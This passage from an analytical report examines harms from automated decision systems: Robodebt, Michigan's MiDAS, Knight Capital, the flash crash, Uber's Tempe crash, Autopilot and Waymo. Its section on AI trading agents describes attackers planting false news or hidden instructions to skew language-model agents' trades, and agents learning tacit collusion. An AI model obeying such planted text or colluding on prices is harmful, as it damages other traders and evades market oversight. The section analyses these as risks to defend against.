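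Staff could make fraud findings themselves, but they used the same logic trees as MiDAS. A person required to find fraud whenever a form is missing will make the same mistake as a program with the same rule. The share of errors caught (r in the formula for expected harm) depends on whether reviewers may reject the rule that produces the errors, and in Michigan it seems they mostly could not.

### Robodebt

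Australia's Department of Human Services ran Robodebt from 2015 until November 2019. The system compared the fortnightly income people had reported to the welfare office with the annual income their employers had reported to the tax office. If the two did not match and the person failed to explain the difference, the system spread the annual income evenly over the year, or over the period of employment, and calculated a debt from the result.

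Suppose, with simplified numbers, that a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for the first half of a year, then loses her job and receives benefits for the other 13 fortnights. She correctly reports no earnings while on benefits. Her employer reports A$13,000 for the year, which the department averages to A$500 for each of the 26 fortnights. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, the department calculates an overpayment of A$200 for each of the 13 fortnights on benefits and demands A$2,600 that she does not owe.

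Averaging gives the right answer for someone whose pay never changes. But people on student and unemployment payments often have irregular work, so the method was least reliable for the people whose debts it was meant to calculate.

The scheme also reversed the burden of proof. Before Robodebt, staff who noticed a mismatch would usually seek pay records before claiming a debt. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from several years earlier. If they could not find the payslips or never saw the letter, the department used the averaged figure. Removing the staff work also let the department pursue far more mismatches. It had been checking about 20,000 a year, and at the peak of Robodebt it started about that many in a week.

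A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported on Robodebt in July 2023. Its head, the former judge Catherine Holmes, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Social security law based entitlements on what a person actually earned each fortnight, which averaged income does not prove. Government lawyers had raised this problem in 2014, before the scheme began, but the proposal to Cabinet did not disclose it. Officials kept using averaging after members of an appeals tribunal rejected debts based on it. The commission also heard from the families of people who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

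### The rule and the machine

Officials in Michigan and Australia chose a rule that made people pay based on an average or an unanswered letter, and they defended it when others objected. Many documents record the choice in Michigan.

CSG Government Solutions, a consulting company that advised the agency, recommended spreading earnings over the period if neither the employer nor the claimant provided usable figures. It also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because they thought it too harsh on claimants. But it proposed that an examiner review the decision MiDAS suggested, rather than leaving the decision to MiDAS alone. Examiners would have needed a manager's approval only if they disagreed with MiDAS, so this plan would also have favoured accepting its answer.

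The agency went further and let MiDAS decide fraud cases. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who helped run the agency's policy work, testified that he had advised against the fraud decision trees and that his advice "went unheeded", according to a later opinion in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*. The director switched off automated fraud findings in August 2015, after staff told her that MiDAS was finding fraud too often. The next month, the U.S. Department of Labor warned her that an automated system was not allowed to make such findings. She replied that the agency's staff had searched the federal rules and found no such limit.

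Michigan also had little financial reason to look for errors. Michigan Public reported that the fund receiving penalties and interest grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016. The legislature used $10 million of it to help balance the state budget.

Autonomy still mattered. Staff who thought fraud findings too harsh had been protecting claimants from bad accusations, whether or not the rules supported them, and automation removed most of that protection. It also let both governments apply a bad rule to far more people than their staff could have handled.

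The rule is also hard to separate from the delegation of decisions to a machine. Treating a claimant's silence as proof meant deciding not to investigate, which is where the savings came from. In a real human review, an official would have contacted the claimant, checked pay for the weeks in question and been free to drop the case. Such reviews would probably have prevented most of the false findings in both countries, but they would have replaced the rule as well as the machine. An official who merely confirmed the averaged figure would have prevented very few. Australian staff applied averaging by hand in some cases, and those debts had the same flaw.

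A more capable system with the same authority would have solved only some of the problems. MiDAS often accused people without all the information it needed because it failed to import data, according to records obtained by the *Detroit Free Press* and described in Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*. An agency spokesman insisted that "there's nothing wrong with the system" and blamed employers for inaccurate information, as WDET reported in *Feds say Michigan Must Reopen Unemployment Fraud Cases*. Whoever was at fault, complete weekly pay records would have removed many of the errors. But no program could have worked out from a missing reply whether someone had lied. A more capable Robodebt also could not have recovered fortnightly earnings from an annual total, because the total does not contain them.

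The institutional account therefore explains most of why the decisions were wrong, and delegation explains much of why there were so many. Low capability mattered less than either, because a more intelligent program would also have lacked the evidence it needed to decide correctly.

### Compensation and litigation

Michigan's review followed a separate lawsuit, *Zynda v. Arwood*, in which the state agreed to suspend collection and recheck the automated findings. By August 2017 the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million. The legislature also banned fraud findings based solely on computer-identified discrepancies, an early legal limit on fully automated decisions.

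Damages took much longer. Grant Bauserman had appealed on time against a demand for $19,910, but the agency took his tax refund anyway. It later declared its findings void and returned the money. He and others sued for compensation, and in 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that such claims had to be filed within six months of losing the property, which reduced the number of people who could be paid. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the same court held by four votes to three that people could seek damages from the state for violations of their constitutional right to due process. The Court of Claims gave final approval to a $20 million settlement in January 2024, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). More than 3,000 people shared it, according to *Bauserman Class Action Settlement Granted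 Final Approval*, by the claimants' law firm, Pitt McGehee Palmer Bonanni & Rivers. They were a small fraction of those whom the agency had wrongly accused.

Holding individual officials liable was harder. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit ruled for two agency supervisors. By then only four claimants remained in the case, and the court found that the procedures used in their cases had not violated any clearly established law.

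In Australia, the government conceded in a Federal Court case in November 2019 that a debt based on averaging was invalid, and announced refunds the next year. A class action settlement in 2021 added A$112 million in compensation to about A$750 million in repayments. After the Royal Commission revealed how much officials had known, the claimants reopened the case, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, subject to court approval. In February 2025, the National Anti-Corruption Commission reversed its initial decision not to investigate six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it.

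In May 2025 a judge approved a $55 million settlement in another case against Michigan's agency, this one over pandemic benefits (Ferguson, 2025, *Mich. Judge Gives Final OK To $55M Pandemic Aid Deal*). More than 23,000 people said the agency had wrongly told them to repay money before it had dealt with their protests or appeals, according to the agency's *New date set for final hearing in pandemic era class action* (2025). Years earlier, the agency had stopped letting MiDAS decide who had committed fraud. The complaint was about collecting too early, which an agency can do with or without an automated system.

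## Automated trading and the Knight Capital loss

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a stockbroking firm in New Jersey, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes because a program kept sending orders to the stock market when it should have stopped. The U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, reconstructed the failure in the order that settled its case against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

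### How the router failed

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in shares listed in the United States. Its router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges and other trading venues. Power Peg, an old function in the router, counted the shares traded so that it could stop once it had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting step to another part of the router without retesting Power Peg. From then on, Power Peg would send orders indefinitely if switched on.

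In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had once activated Power Peg, the old code Knight meant to delete at the same time. Its staff began installing the new code in stages on 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

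At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began emailing a group of staff messages that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff did not usually read them as they came in, and nobody acted on them.

After the market opened, seven servers handled their orders correctly. The eighth kept sending new orders to fill customer orders it had already filled. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customer orders were complete but did not send that information to the router. From 212 customer orders, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering more than 397 million shares. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. In the other 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own and would have to buy back. The SEC's (2013)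 press release says Knight sent 4 million orders, but the SEC's legal order reports 4 million completed trades and gives the number of orders only as "millions".

Other investors traded at distorted prices. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013), the losses brought Knight to the edge of bankruptcy. Within a year, its parent company had merged with another trading firm.

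### Why simple software did so much damage

The router had standing authority to trade with Knight's money, and it made about 1,500 trades a second. In the formula for expected harm, the loss per error (L) averaged only about $115, but almost all of the 4 million trades (N) were errors.

Knight also had no working limit on its total exposure. The unwanted shares went into an account with a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop the router from sending orders. If the positions built up evenly, the account passed its limit within the first second. A limit that blocked further orders would have kept the loss very small, and even one that took a minute to take effect would have held it to around $10 million.

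Senior staff saw large positions building up when the market opened, but their monitoring tool gave no alerts, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. The router stayed connected to the market while technicians looked for the fault. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which caused those servers to malfunction in the same way as the eighth. Having a human on the loop did not help much, because the staff had no diagnosis and no instructions on when to disconnect the router.

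Having a person approve each decision would not have been practical either. The 212 customer orders were legitimate, so a reviewer would have had no reason to reject them. Checking the 4 million trades that followed, at five seconds each, would have taken one person more than 230 days without a break. Human review would have been much more useful when Knight installed the code. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have prevented the event.

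A better program with the same authority would also have prevented this loss. It needed only to count shares, as the old code could until 2005, but that ability would not have protected Knight from other faults. The firm had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, after a trading desk mistakenly kept using test data when the market opened. Knight fixed the system involved but did not consider whether it could stop erroneous orders from its other systems.

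### The crash of 6 May 2010

Automated trading can do harm even when each program follows its instructions. On 6 May 2010, American share indices that were already down more than 4% fell another 5–6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, traced the sequence of events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

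At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund group began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a fall. E-Minis are futures that follow the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The group used a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. News of the European debt crisis had already unsettled the market, and there were fewer buyers than usual.

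Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very rapidly and avoid holding much for long. They soon resold, often to one another, which raised the trading volume and made the fund's program sell faster. In one 14-second period, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. The heavy trading made the program sell as if there were strong demand, when there was hardly any. The E-Mini fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes.

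The fall spread to ordinary shares, partly because some firms bought cheap E-Minis and sold the matching shares. Many firms that usually stand ready to buy had programmed their systems to pause after sharp price moves so that staff could assess the situation. Some staff feared a disaster they had not yet heard about, and a significant number of firms withdrew completely. Others traded by hand but could cover only some of their usual stocks because volume had risen nearly tenfold. With few real offers left, some orders were filled against placeholder quotes at one cent or $100,000 a share. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their earlier levels.

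It is hard to identify a program that malfunctioned. *The Flash Crash*, a study of trading records for the E-Mini, found that high-frequency traders behaved as they had on the previous three days and did not cause the crash. This is compatible with the regulators' account, because a strategy that is harmless in a calm market can add to a fall in prices when buyers are scarce.

The fund group's choice of program was still a human decision, and probably a poor one. Within the previous year, the group had made another sale at least as large, using some manual trading and programs that took price and time into account. The first 75,000 contracts in that sale took more than five hours to sell, compared with 20 minutes on 6 May. But the two sales differed in both human involvement and software, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered. A program that slowed down as prices fell might have worked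 just as well without any manual trading.

The E-Mini stopped falling after an automatic system at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in it for five seconds. Buyers returned and the price began to recover, even though the fund's program kept selling for about another six minutes. The timing suggests that the pause caused the recovery, but one event is not enough to prove it. The exchange's pause stopped both buying and selling, whereas the firms' separate pauses removed buyers while other sell orders kept arriving.

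### Automatic limits and trading halts

The main rule on limits for individual firms took effect after the 2010 crash but before Knight's loss. The SEC proposed *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* in January 2010 and adopted the final version that November. It requires brokers to have controls that block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or look erroneous or duplicated. According to the SEC's guide to *Rule 15c3-5*, the rule also effectively ended "naked" access, in which orders reached an exchange without such filters.

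Knight was therefore already legally required to have the limit that would have saved it. In its own compliance review, Knight had concluded that it met the rule after mostly listing its existing controls and confirming that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the first enforcement case under the rule.

After the 2010 crash, regulators also introduced halts for individual stocks. At first, trading in a stock stopped for five minutes if its price had moved by 10% in the previous five. In April 2013 they replaced this rule with price bands, described in the law firm Cooley's *SEC Approves Two Pilot Programs to Address Market Volatility*. The SEC also lowered the thresholds for halting the whole market. The old thresholds, falls of 10%, 20% and 30%, had not triggered a halt in 2010 (trade publication WatersTechnology,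 *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules*). The table shows the main controls as designed, but omits the wider price bands for cheap stocks and for the start and end of the day.

| Control | Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure limit | An order would take a customer or firm past its credit or capital limit | Blocks the order |
| Price band | A trade would be more than 5% (most heavily traded stocks) or 10% (others) from the average price of the past five minutes | Prevents the trade |
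| Trading pause | Trading cannot take place within the band for more than 15 seconds | Stops trading in that stock for five minutes |
| Market-wide halt | The S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% below the previous day's close | Stops trading in all stocks for 15 minutes or the rest of the day |

Price bands and exposure limits guard against different failures. A firm can build up a ruinous position across many stocks without moving any one price very far, so price bands alone might not have saved Knight. Exposure limits would not necessarily have prevented the 2010 crash, because many firms could stay within their own limits while prices collapsed.

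The evidence on price bands is fairly good. When the SEC made them permanent in its *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2019), it cited work by its own economists that found less extreme short-term volatility than under the earlier halts. In more than 90% of cases where a stock reached the edge of its band, trading returned to normal within five seconds, without a pause. Another analysis found more pauses and cancelled trades in less heavily traded stocks, but it covered a period before regulators corrected a flaw in how the system set its reference prices.

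Halts can also get in the way of legitimate trading. After repeated pauses on 24 August 2015, the exchanges had to change how they reopened stocks. Price bands must be wide enough to let prices adjust to real news but narrow enough to block trades at absurd prices. In 2018 the exchanges estimated that narrower bands in the first 15 minutes of trading could quadruple how often stocks reached the limit. The SEC still approved the narrower bands, and the exchanges expected traders to adapt.

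None of these controls requires a person to approve individual trades. People set the limits in advance, and computers enforce them. The trading programs keep their decision autonomy but lose some authority. This counts against the claim that only human approval can remedy harmful delegation, though it supports the view that unlimited delegation was part of the problem.

The method suits markets because a computer can check prices and positions before each order, and exchanges can pause trading or cancel some bad trades. A benefits agency, by contrast, has no live count of its false accusations. It could cap the number of penalty notices it sends, but this would stop correct notices as well as wrong ones.

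### AI agents in markets

The programs in 2010 and 2012 followed fixed instructions. Agents that use language models can interpret news and form their own expectations about prices, which has raised new concerns. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) reports that in June 2026, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent SEC Chair Paul Atkins 13 questions about "correlated trading decisions" and herding by AI agents at registered brokerages. The letter is not evidence that such agents have already disrupted a market.

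*Agentic Trading* (2026) describes flash crashes as plausible if many agents run on similar models, take similar positions and then try to sell at once. This reasoning resembles the regulators' account of the 2010 flash crash. Buying a more capable model would not help much then if everyone else bought the same one.

*Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) provides experimental evidence, though only from a simulation. Fourteen leading language models traded in an artificial market that collected bids and offers and set a single price. The models reproduced patterns known from research on human investors, including some that lead to price bubbles, and they acted on their expectations very consistently. Changing their instructions changed how they traded and how stable the market was, so the paper recommends including safeguards in trading agents' instructions. Such safeguards may help, but unlike an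 exposure limit, they depend on the model following them.

Attackers could also exploit these agents. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* describes how they might plant false news or hidden instructions that cause small, harmful changes in the agents' trades, which other traders then amplify. If each trade were small enough, no firm would reach its exposure limit, and only a market-wide control might respond.

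Existing controls would be even less useful against tacit collusion, which *Agentic Trading* also describes as plausible. Agents that trade with one another repeatedly could learn, without communicating, to keep prices favourable to themselves. Prices might then stay wrong for months without the sudden moves or oversized positions that trigger a halt.

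## Driver assistance and driverless taxis

Cars on public roads now range from those that a person drives without help to taxis with nobody at the wheel, so degrees of autonomy can be compared more directly in driving than in benefits or trading. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts cars into six levels by who does the driving. At Level 0 a person drives, though the car may give warnings or brake in an emergency. A Level 1 car helps with either steering or speed. A Level 2 car controls both, but its driver must watch the road constantly and take over when necessary.

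From Level 3 upwards, the car does all the driving under set conditions. A Level 3 car may still need its driver to take over, whereas a Level 4 car needs no driver within its limits, such as a mapped part of a city. A Level 5 car, which nobody yet sells, would drive anywhere a person could. The levels describe how the driving is divided between car and driver, not how well the car drives, so a bad Level 4 car could be more dangerous than a good Level 2 car.

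### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system. Uber was aiming for Level 4, but an employee in the driver's seat had to watch the road and take over in an emergency, so in practice she had the job of a Level 2 driver. The U.S. National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

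| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, changing several times | Standing still, or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, then travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around it |
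| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; held back from braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alarm and planned to slow gradually |

Herzberg was walking steadily across the road and the sensors detected her in time, but the software never correctly predicted her path. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. The software could recognise pedestrians but did not account for them crossing away from a crosswalk, even though Uber trained its operators to watch for people doing this.

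Uber had also programmed the software to delay hard braking, because it worried that false alarms would cause needless violent stops. When a hazard called for hard braking, the car waited one second while it rechecked the hazard or the operator took over, but it did not alert her during that second. After that, it would brake hard only if doing so could prevent the crash entirely. If hard braking could only make the impact less severe, the car sounded an alarm and began to slow gradually. The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit Herzberg.

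The one-second wait probably mattered less than the late recognition. Uber limited deceleration to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s² per second. The car would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking, but the software recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. By a rough calculation, braking immediately within these limits would have slowed the car from 43 mph to about 35 mph by impact.

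The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. She looked down again about six seconds before impact and looked up with about one second left. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start reacting in time to prevent the crash.

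Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own collision warnings and automatic emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's if they conflicted. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system active, assuming ideal sensors. The simulated car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations of her movements and slowed to less than 10 mph in the other three.

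About five months before the crash, Uber had stopped putting a second employee in each test car, which allowed it to run more cars. Cameras filmed the remaining operator, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings, even though the company had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule in less than a year. Uber's test division had no safety department, and Arizona did not require the company to apply for permission or submit a safety plan.

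An attentive operator would probably have prevented the death, and so would better software with the same authority over the car. Uber simulated the crash with revised software that kept each object's history and allowed for people crossing the road anywhere. The revised software began braking more than four seconds before the original impact, though Uber was testing its own fix.

Volvo's result is harder to reconcile with the delegation account. Automatic emergency braking acts without anyone's approval, so giving the car more freedom to act would probably have saved Herzberg. Volvo's system was better than Uber's at emergency braking, the one task that mattered in this crash, although it could not have driven the route by itself.

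### The operator's job

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described the operator's problem 35 years earlier in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt mainly with industrial plants. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then ask a person to watch the machine and step in when it fails. But people are bad at watching for something that rarely happens, and Bainbridge cited research in which attention declined within half an hour. The operator also gets less practice at the job, yet has to take over in the hardest situations, which the designers could not automate. A more reliable machine may need a better-trained operator, because the operator will have little experience of its failures.

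The operator in Tempe had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself, and Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times. The NTSB cited research showing that people are less likely to detect a failure in a system that rarely fails. Mitchell and colleagues raised a similar concern about AI agents.

Streaming a show broke Uber's rules and is worse than a lapse of attention, but the NTSB described the operator's prolonged distraction as a typical effect of complacency about automation. Uber should have expected some operators to stop watching, for the reasons Bainbridge gives, though this does not excuse the operator.

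The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a common consequence of such arrangements in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that when an automated system fails, a human operator can likewise absorb the blame, even with little control over the system's behaviour, and that this protects the system and the company behind it.

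The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor safety practices, Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors. Prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for charging Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

Elish's term fits this case only partly. The operator could have stopped the car by pressing the brake, and she chose not to watch the road. But other people, none of whom faced charges, decided that she should work alone, that the Volvo's emergency braking should be off and that the software should give her no early alert.

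### Tesla's Autopilot

Uber trained its operators for at least three weeks but could not keep all of them attentive. Ordinary car owners have much the same job when they use Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system that steers and controls speed.

In April 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, closed an investigation of about two million Teslas. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), the agency reviewed 956 crashes and set aside about half, for reasons such as missing data or another driver's fault. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. Another 145 Teslas ran off slippery roads, and in 111 cases the driver had apparently switched off the automatic steering by accident.

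A companion document, NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), describes the frontal crashes, which killed 14 people. Investigators could measure how long the hazard had been visible before impact in 109 of these crashes. The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, and for at least ten seconds in 19 of those 59. In a group of 135 crashes with usable records, 82% of drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

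These drivers had satisfied Tesla's checks on their attention and still crashed. NHTSA also criticised how Autopilot shared control. If a driver tried to adjust the steering, Autopilot resisted and then stopped steering, while other manufacturers' systems let the driver steer and then resumed. NHTSA thought Autopilot's response discouraged drivers from taking part in the driving, and that its name encouraged them to trust the car too much. It called Tesla an industry outlier for combining weak checks on attention with a system that did so much of the driving.

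Tesla recalled the cars in December 2023 to improve the warnings, and NHTSA then opened a separate inquiry into whether the changes worked.

The investigation shows how crashes with Autopilot happened, but not whether Autopilot makes crashes more common. It covers only crashes, so it leaves out the occasions when supervision worked, such as when a driver saw a stopped lorry and braked in time. Tesla's own data cannot show this either, because its cars mostly report crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and an airbag deploys in only 18% of crashes reported to American police.

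In April 2019 George McGee was using Autopilot in a Tesla Model S in the Florida Keys when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car went through a stop sign and a red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee responsible for the rest, and ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages, according to the Chinese news site ifeng Tech (凤凰网科技, 2026), relaying a report by Electrek.

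Tesla's appeal was still pending in November 2026. The company blames McGee's recklessness and denies that a defect caused the crash (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026). Benavides's estate and Angulo reply that the jury heard enough evidence that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). If the court upholds the verdict, manufacturers will find it harder to escape liability just because a driver was supposed to be watching.

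### Crash rates of driverless taxis

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs Level 4 taxis with no supervising driver. Its newest figures cover more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. The company reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries (841 fewer) than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. An earlier edition of the data shows 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, 86% fewer involving cyclists and 82% fewer involving motorcycles.

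The figures for the worst crashes are the least certain because there are so few such crashes. For the period up to March 2026, Waymo reported 94% fewer serious crashes than the human benchmark, or 47 fewer, which implies about three crashes instead of 50. With a count that small, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is roughly 82% to 99%. The same method gives about 79% to 84% for all injury crashes up to June. These intervals are somewhat too narrow because they assume the human benchmark is exact.

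Deaths are even rarer. Traffic crashes in the United States kill a little over one person per 100 million miles driven, so average human drivers would be involved in about three deaths over 270 million miles. One death more or fewer would greatly change the comparison. Waymo's data are therefore good evidence about injuries but much weaker evidence about deaths.

Waymo compiles these figures itself, although it must also report crashes to NHTSA. Its employees wrote the main peer-reviewed studies. The 2025 study by Kusano and colleagues covered 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises the study as finding the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections, and a significant reduction in crashes involving only one vehicle. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* uses crash reports from all driverless operators but has no mileage data, so it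 can compare the mix of crashes but not how often they happen. The mix is consistent with the reductions Kusano and colleagues found.

How safe driverless taxis appear also depends on the human benchmark. Waymo uses the average human crash rate on surface streets, excluding freeways, in the areas where it operates. That average includes drunk and exhausted drivers as well as people in old cars without modern safety equipment.

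Waymo and the reinsurance company Swiss Re compared insurance claims for Waymo's cars with claims for human drivers, including people driving the newest cars. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the overall driving population. Compared with people driving the newest cars, the reductions were still 86% and 90%, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Better safety equipment therefore explains little of the difference. The claims study does not show how Waymo compares with a sober, attentive driver.

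### Recalls and investigations

Driverless taxis can have a low average crash rate and still make mistakes that few human drivers would make. In late 2025, Waymo taxis repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. Waymo had designed its software not to hold up buses. According to the recall documents quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, the software could treat a taxi that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus and make it drive on. The school district in Austin, Texas, recorded 19 violations, including one in which a student was still in the road.

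Waymo updated its software in November 2025 and recalled more than 3,000 vehicles the next month. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that Austin recorded at least five violations after the supposed repair. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the update, according to The Straits Times's *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026) reports that the NTSB is also investigating the school bus incidents.

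Other problems followed in 2026:

- In January a Waymo taxi hit a child who ran out from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo says the taxi braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before impact and that an attentive human would have hit the child faster. NHTSA and the NTSB are investigating.
- In April an empty taxi drove into a flooded road. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles, as Fox Business reported in *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026).
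- Taxis entered closed freeway construction zones at least 13 times, which led to a recall of 3,871 vehicles, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026).
- In November California banned Waymo from its freeways after a series of incidents in construction zones. Waymo stopped using freeways across the United States and issued two more recalls, one for closed lanes and one for intersections where a person directs traffic. The Straits Times, in *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026), reports that the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

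An average can hide shared faults like these. A fault in Waymo's software can appear in thousands of taxis, whereas one person who misunderstands a school bus signal endangers the children at one stop. Waymo can also update every taxi at once, and it sent out an interim update for flooded roads on the day of the first incident. In the school bus case, however, an update reached the whole fleet without solving the problem.

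Waymo's competitors have had problems too. Amazon's Zoox recalled its software in May 2025 after one of its taxis crashed in Las Vegas. After 58 incident reports, NHTSA has opened an investigation into Tesla's self-driving software, which still requires a driver to supervise it.

The most serious failure was in October 2023, when a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. A human driver who had seen her go under the car would almost certainly not have moved it. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

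### Does risk rise with autonomy?

Waymo's driverless taxis have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, which suggests that autonomy alone doesn't determine risk. Delegating part of the driving may be more dangerous than delegating all or none of it. A Level 2 car takes over the work that keeps a driver attentive but still relies on that driver to react within seconds in an emergency. The Tempe crash and the Autopilot crashes both fit this explanation.

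Nobody has a reliable crash rate for Autopilot to compare with Waymo's, so the two systems' records do not prove how autonomy affects risk. The cars also differ in much more than autonomy. Waymo's taxis carry more sensors, stay within areas the company has mapped, and belong to a fleet it maintains and can withdraw. Tesla owners can use Autopilot on many roads where Waymo does not operate, including outside the conditions Tesla recommends. Waymo's better record could come from its greater capability or its easier routes, even if the lack of a human driver adds some risk.

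Chen and Shladover (2024) made a fairer comparison by looking only at San Francisco. They found that test cars with safety drivers crashed about as often as Uber's human drivers. Waymo's driverless cars crashed less often than those drivers, and Cruise's more often. The data were early and limited, and a crash rate does not measure severity. Still, both companies had removed the driver in the same city and got opposite results, so the quality of the system and the company running it must have mattered a great deal.

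A better test would run the same software on the same streets with and without a person at the wheel. Companies collect some of this evidence before they remove their safety drivers. But those drivers are paid to stay attentive, and a good company checks that they do, so the results would be weak evidence about someone using Autopilot on the way home from work.

Waymo's trouble on freeways also shows how much risk depends on where a system operates. Its taxis had no driver on city streets or freeways, but freeway construction zones exposed weaknesses that their record on city streets had not. In response, California banned them from freeways but did not require a person at the wheel on other roads.

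## Air defence, target selection and nuclear warning

A driver can check a car's automated decisions by looking through the windscreen, but an air defence crew mostly sees symbols on a screen that a computer has already sorted into aircraft and missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the US Army's Patriot air defence system acted on such symbols and shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people.

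### The Patriot shootdowns

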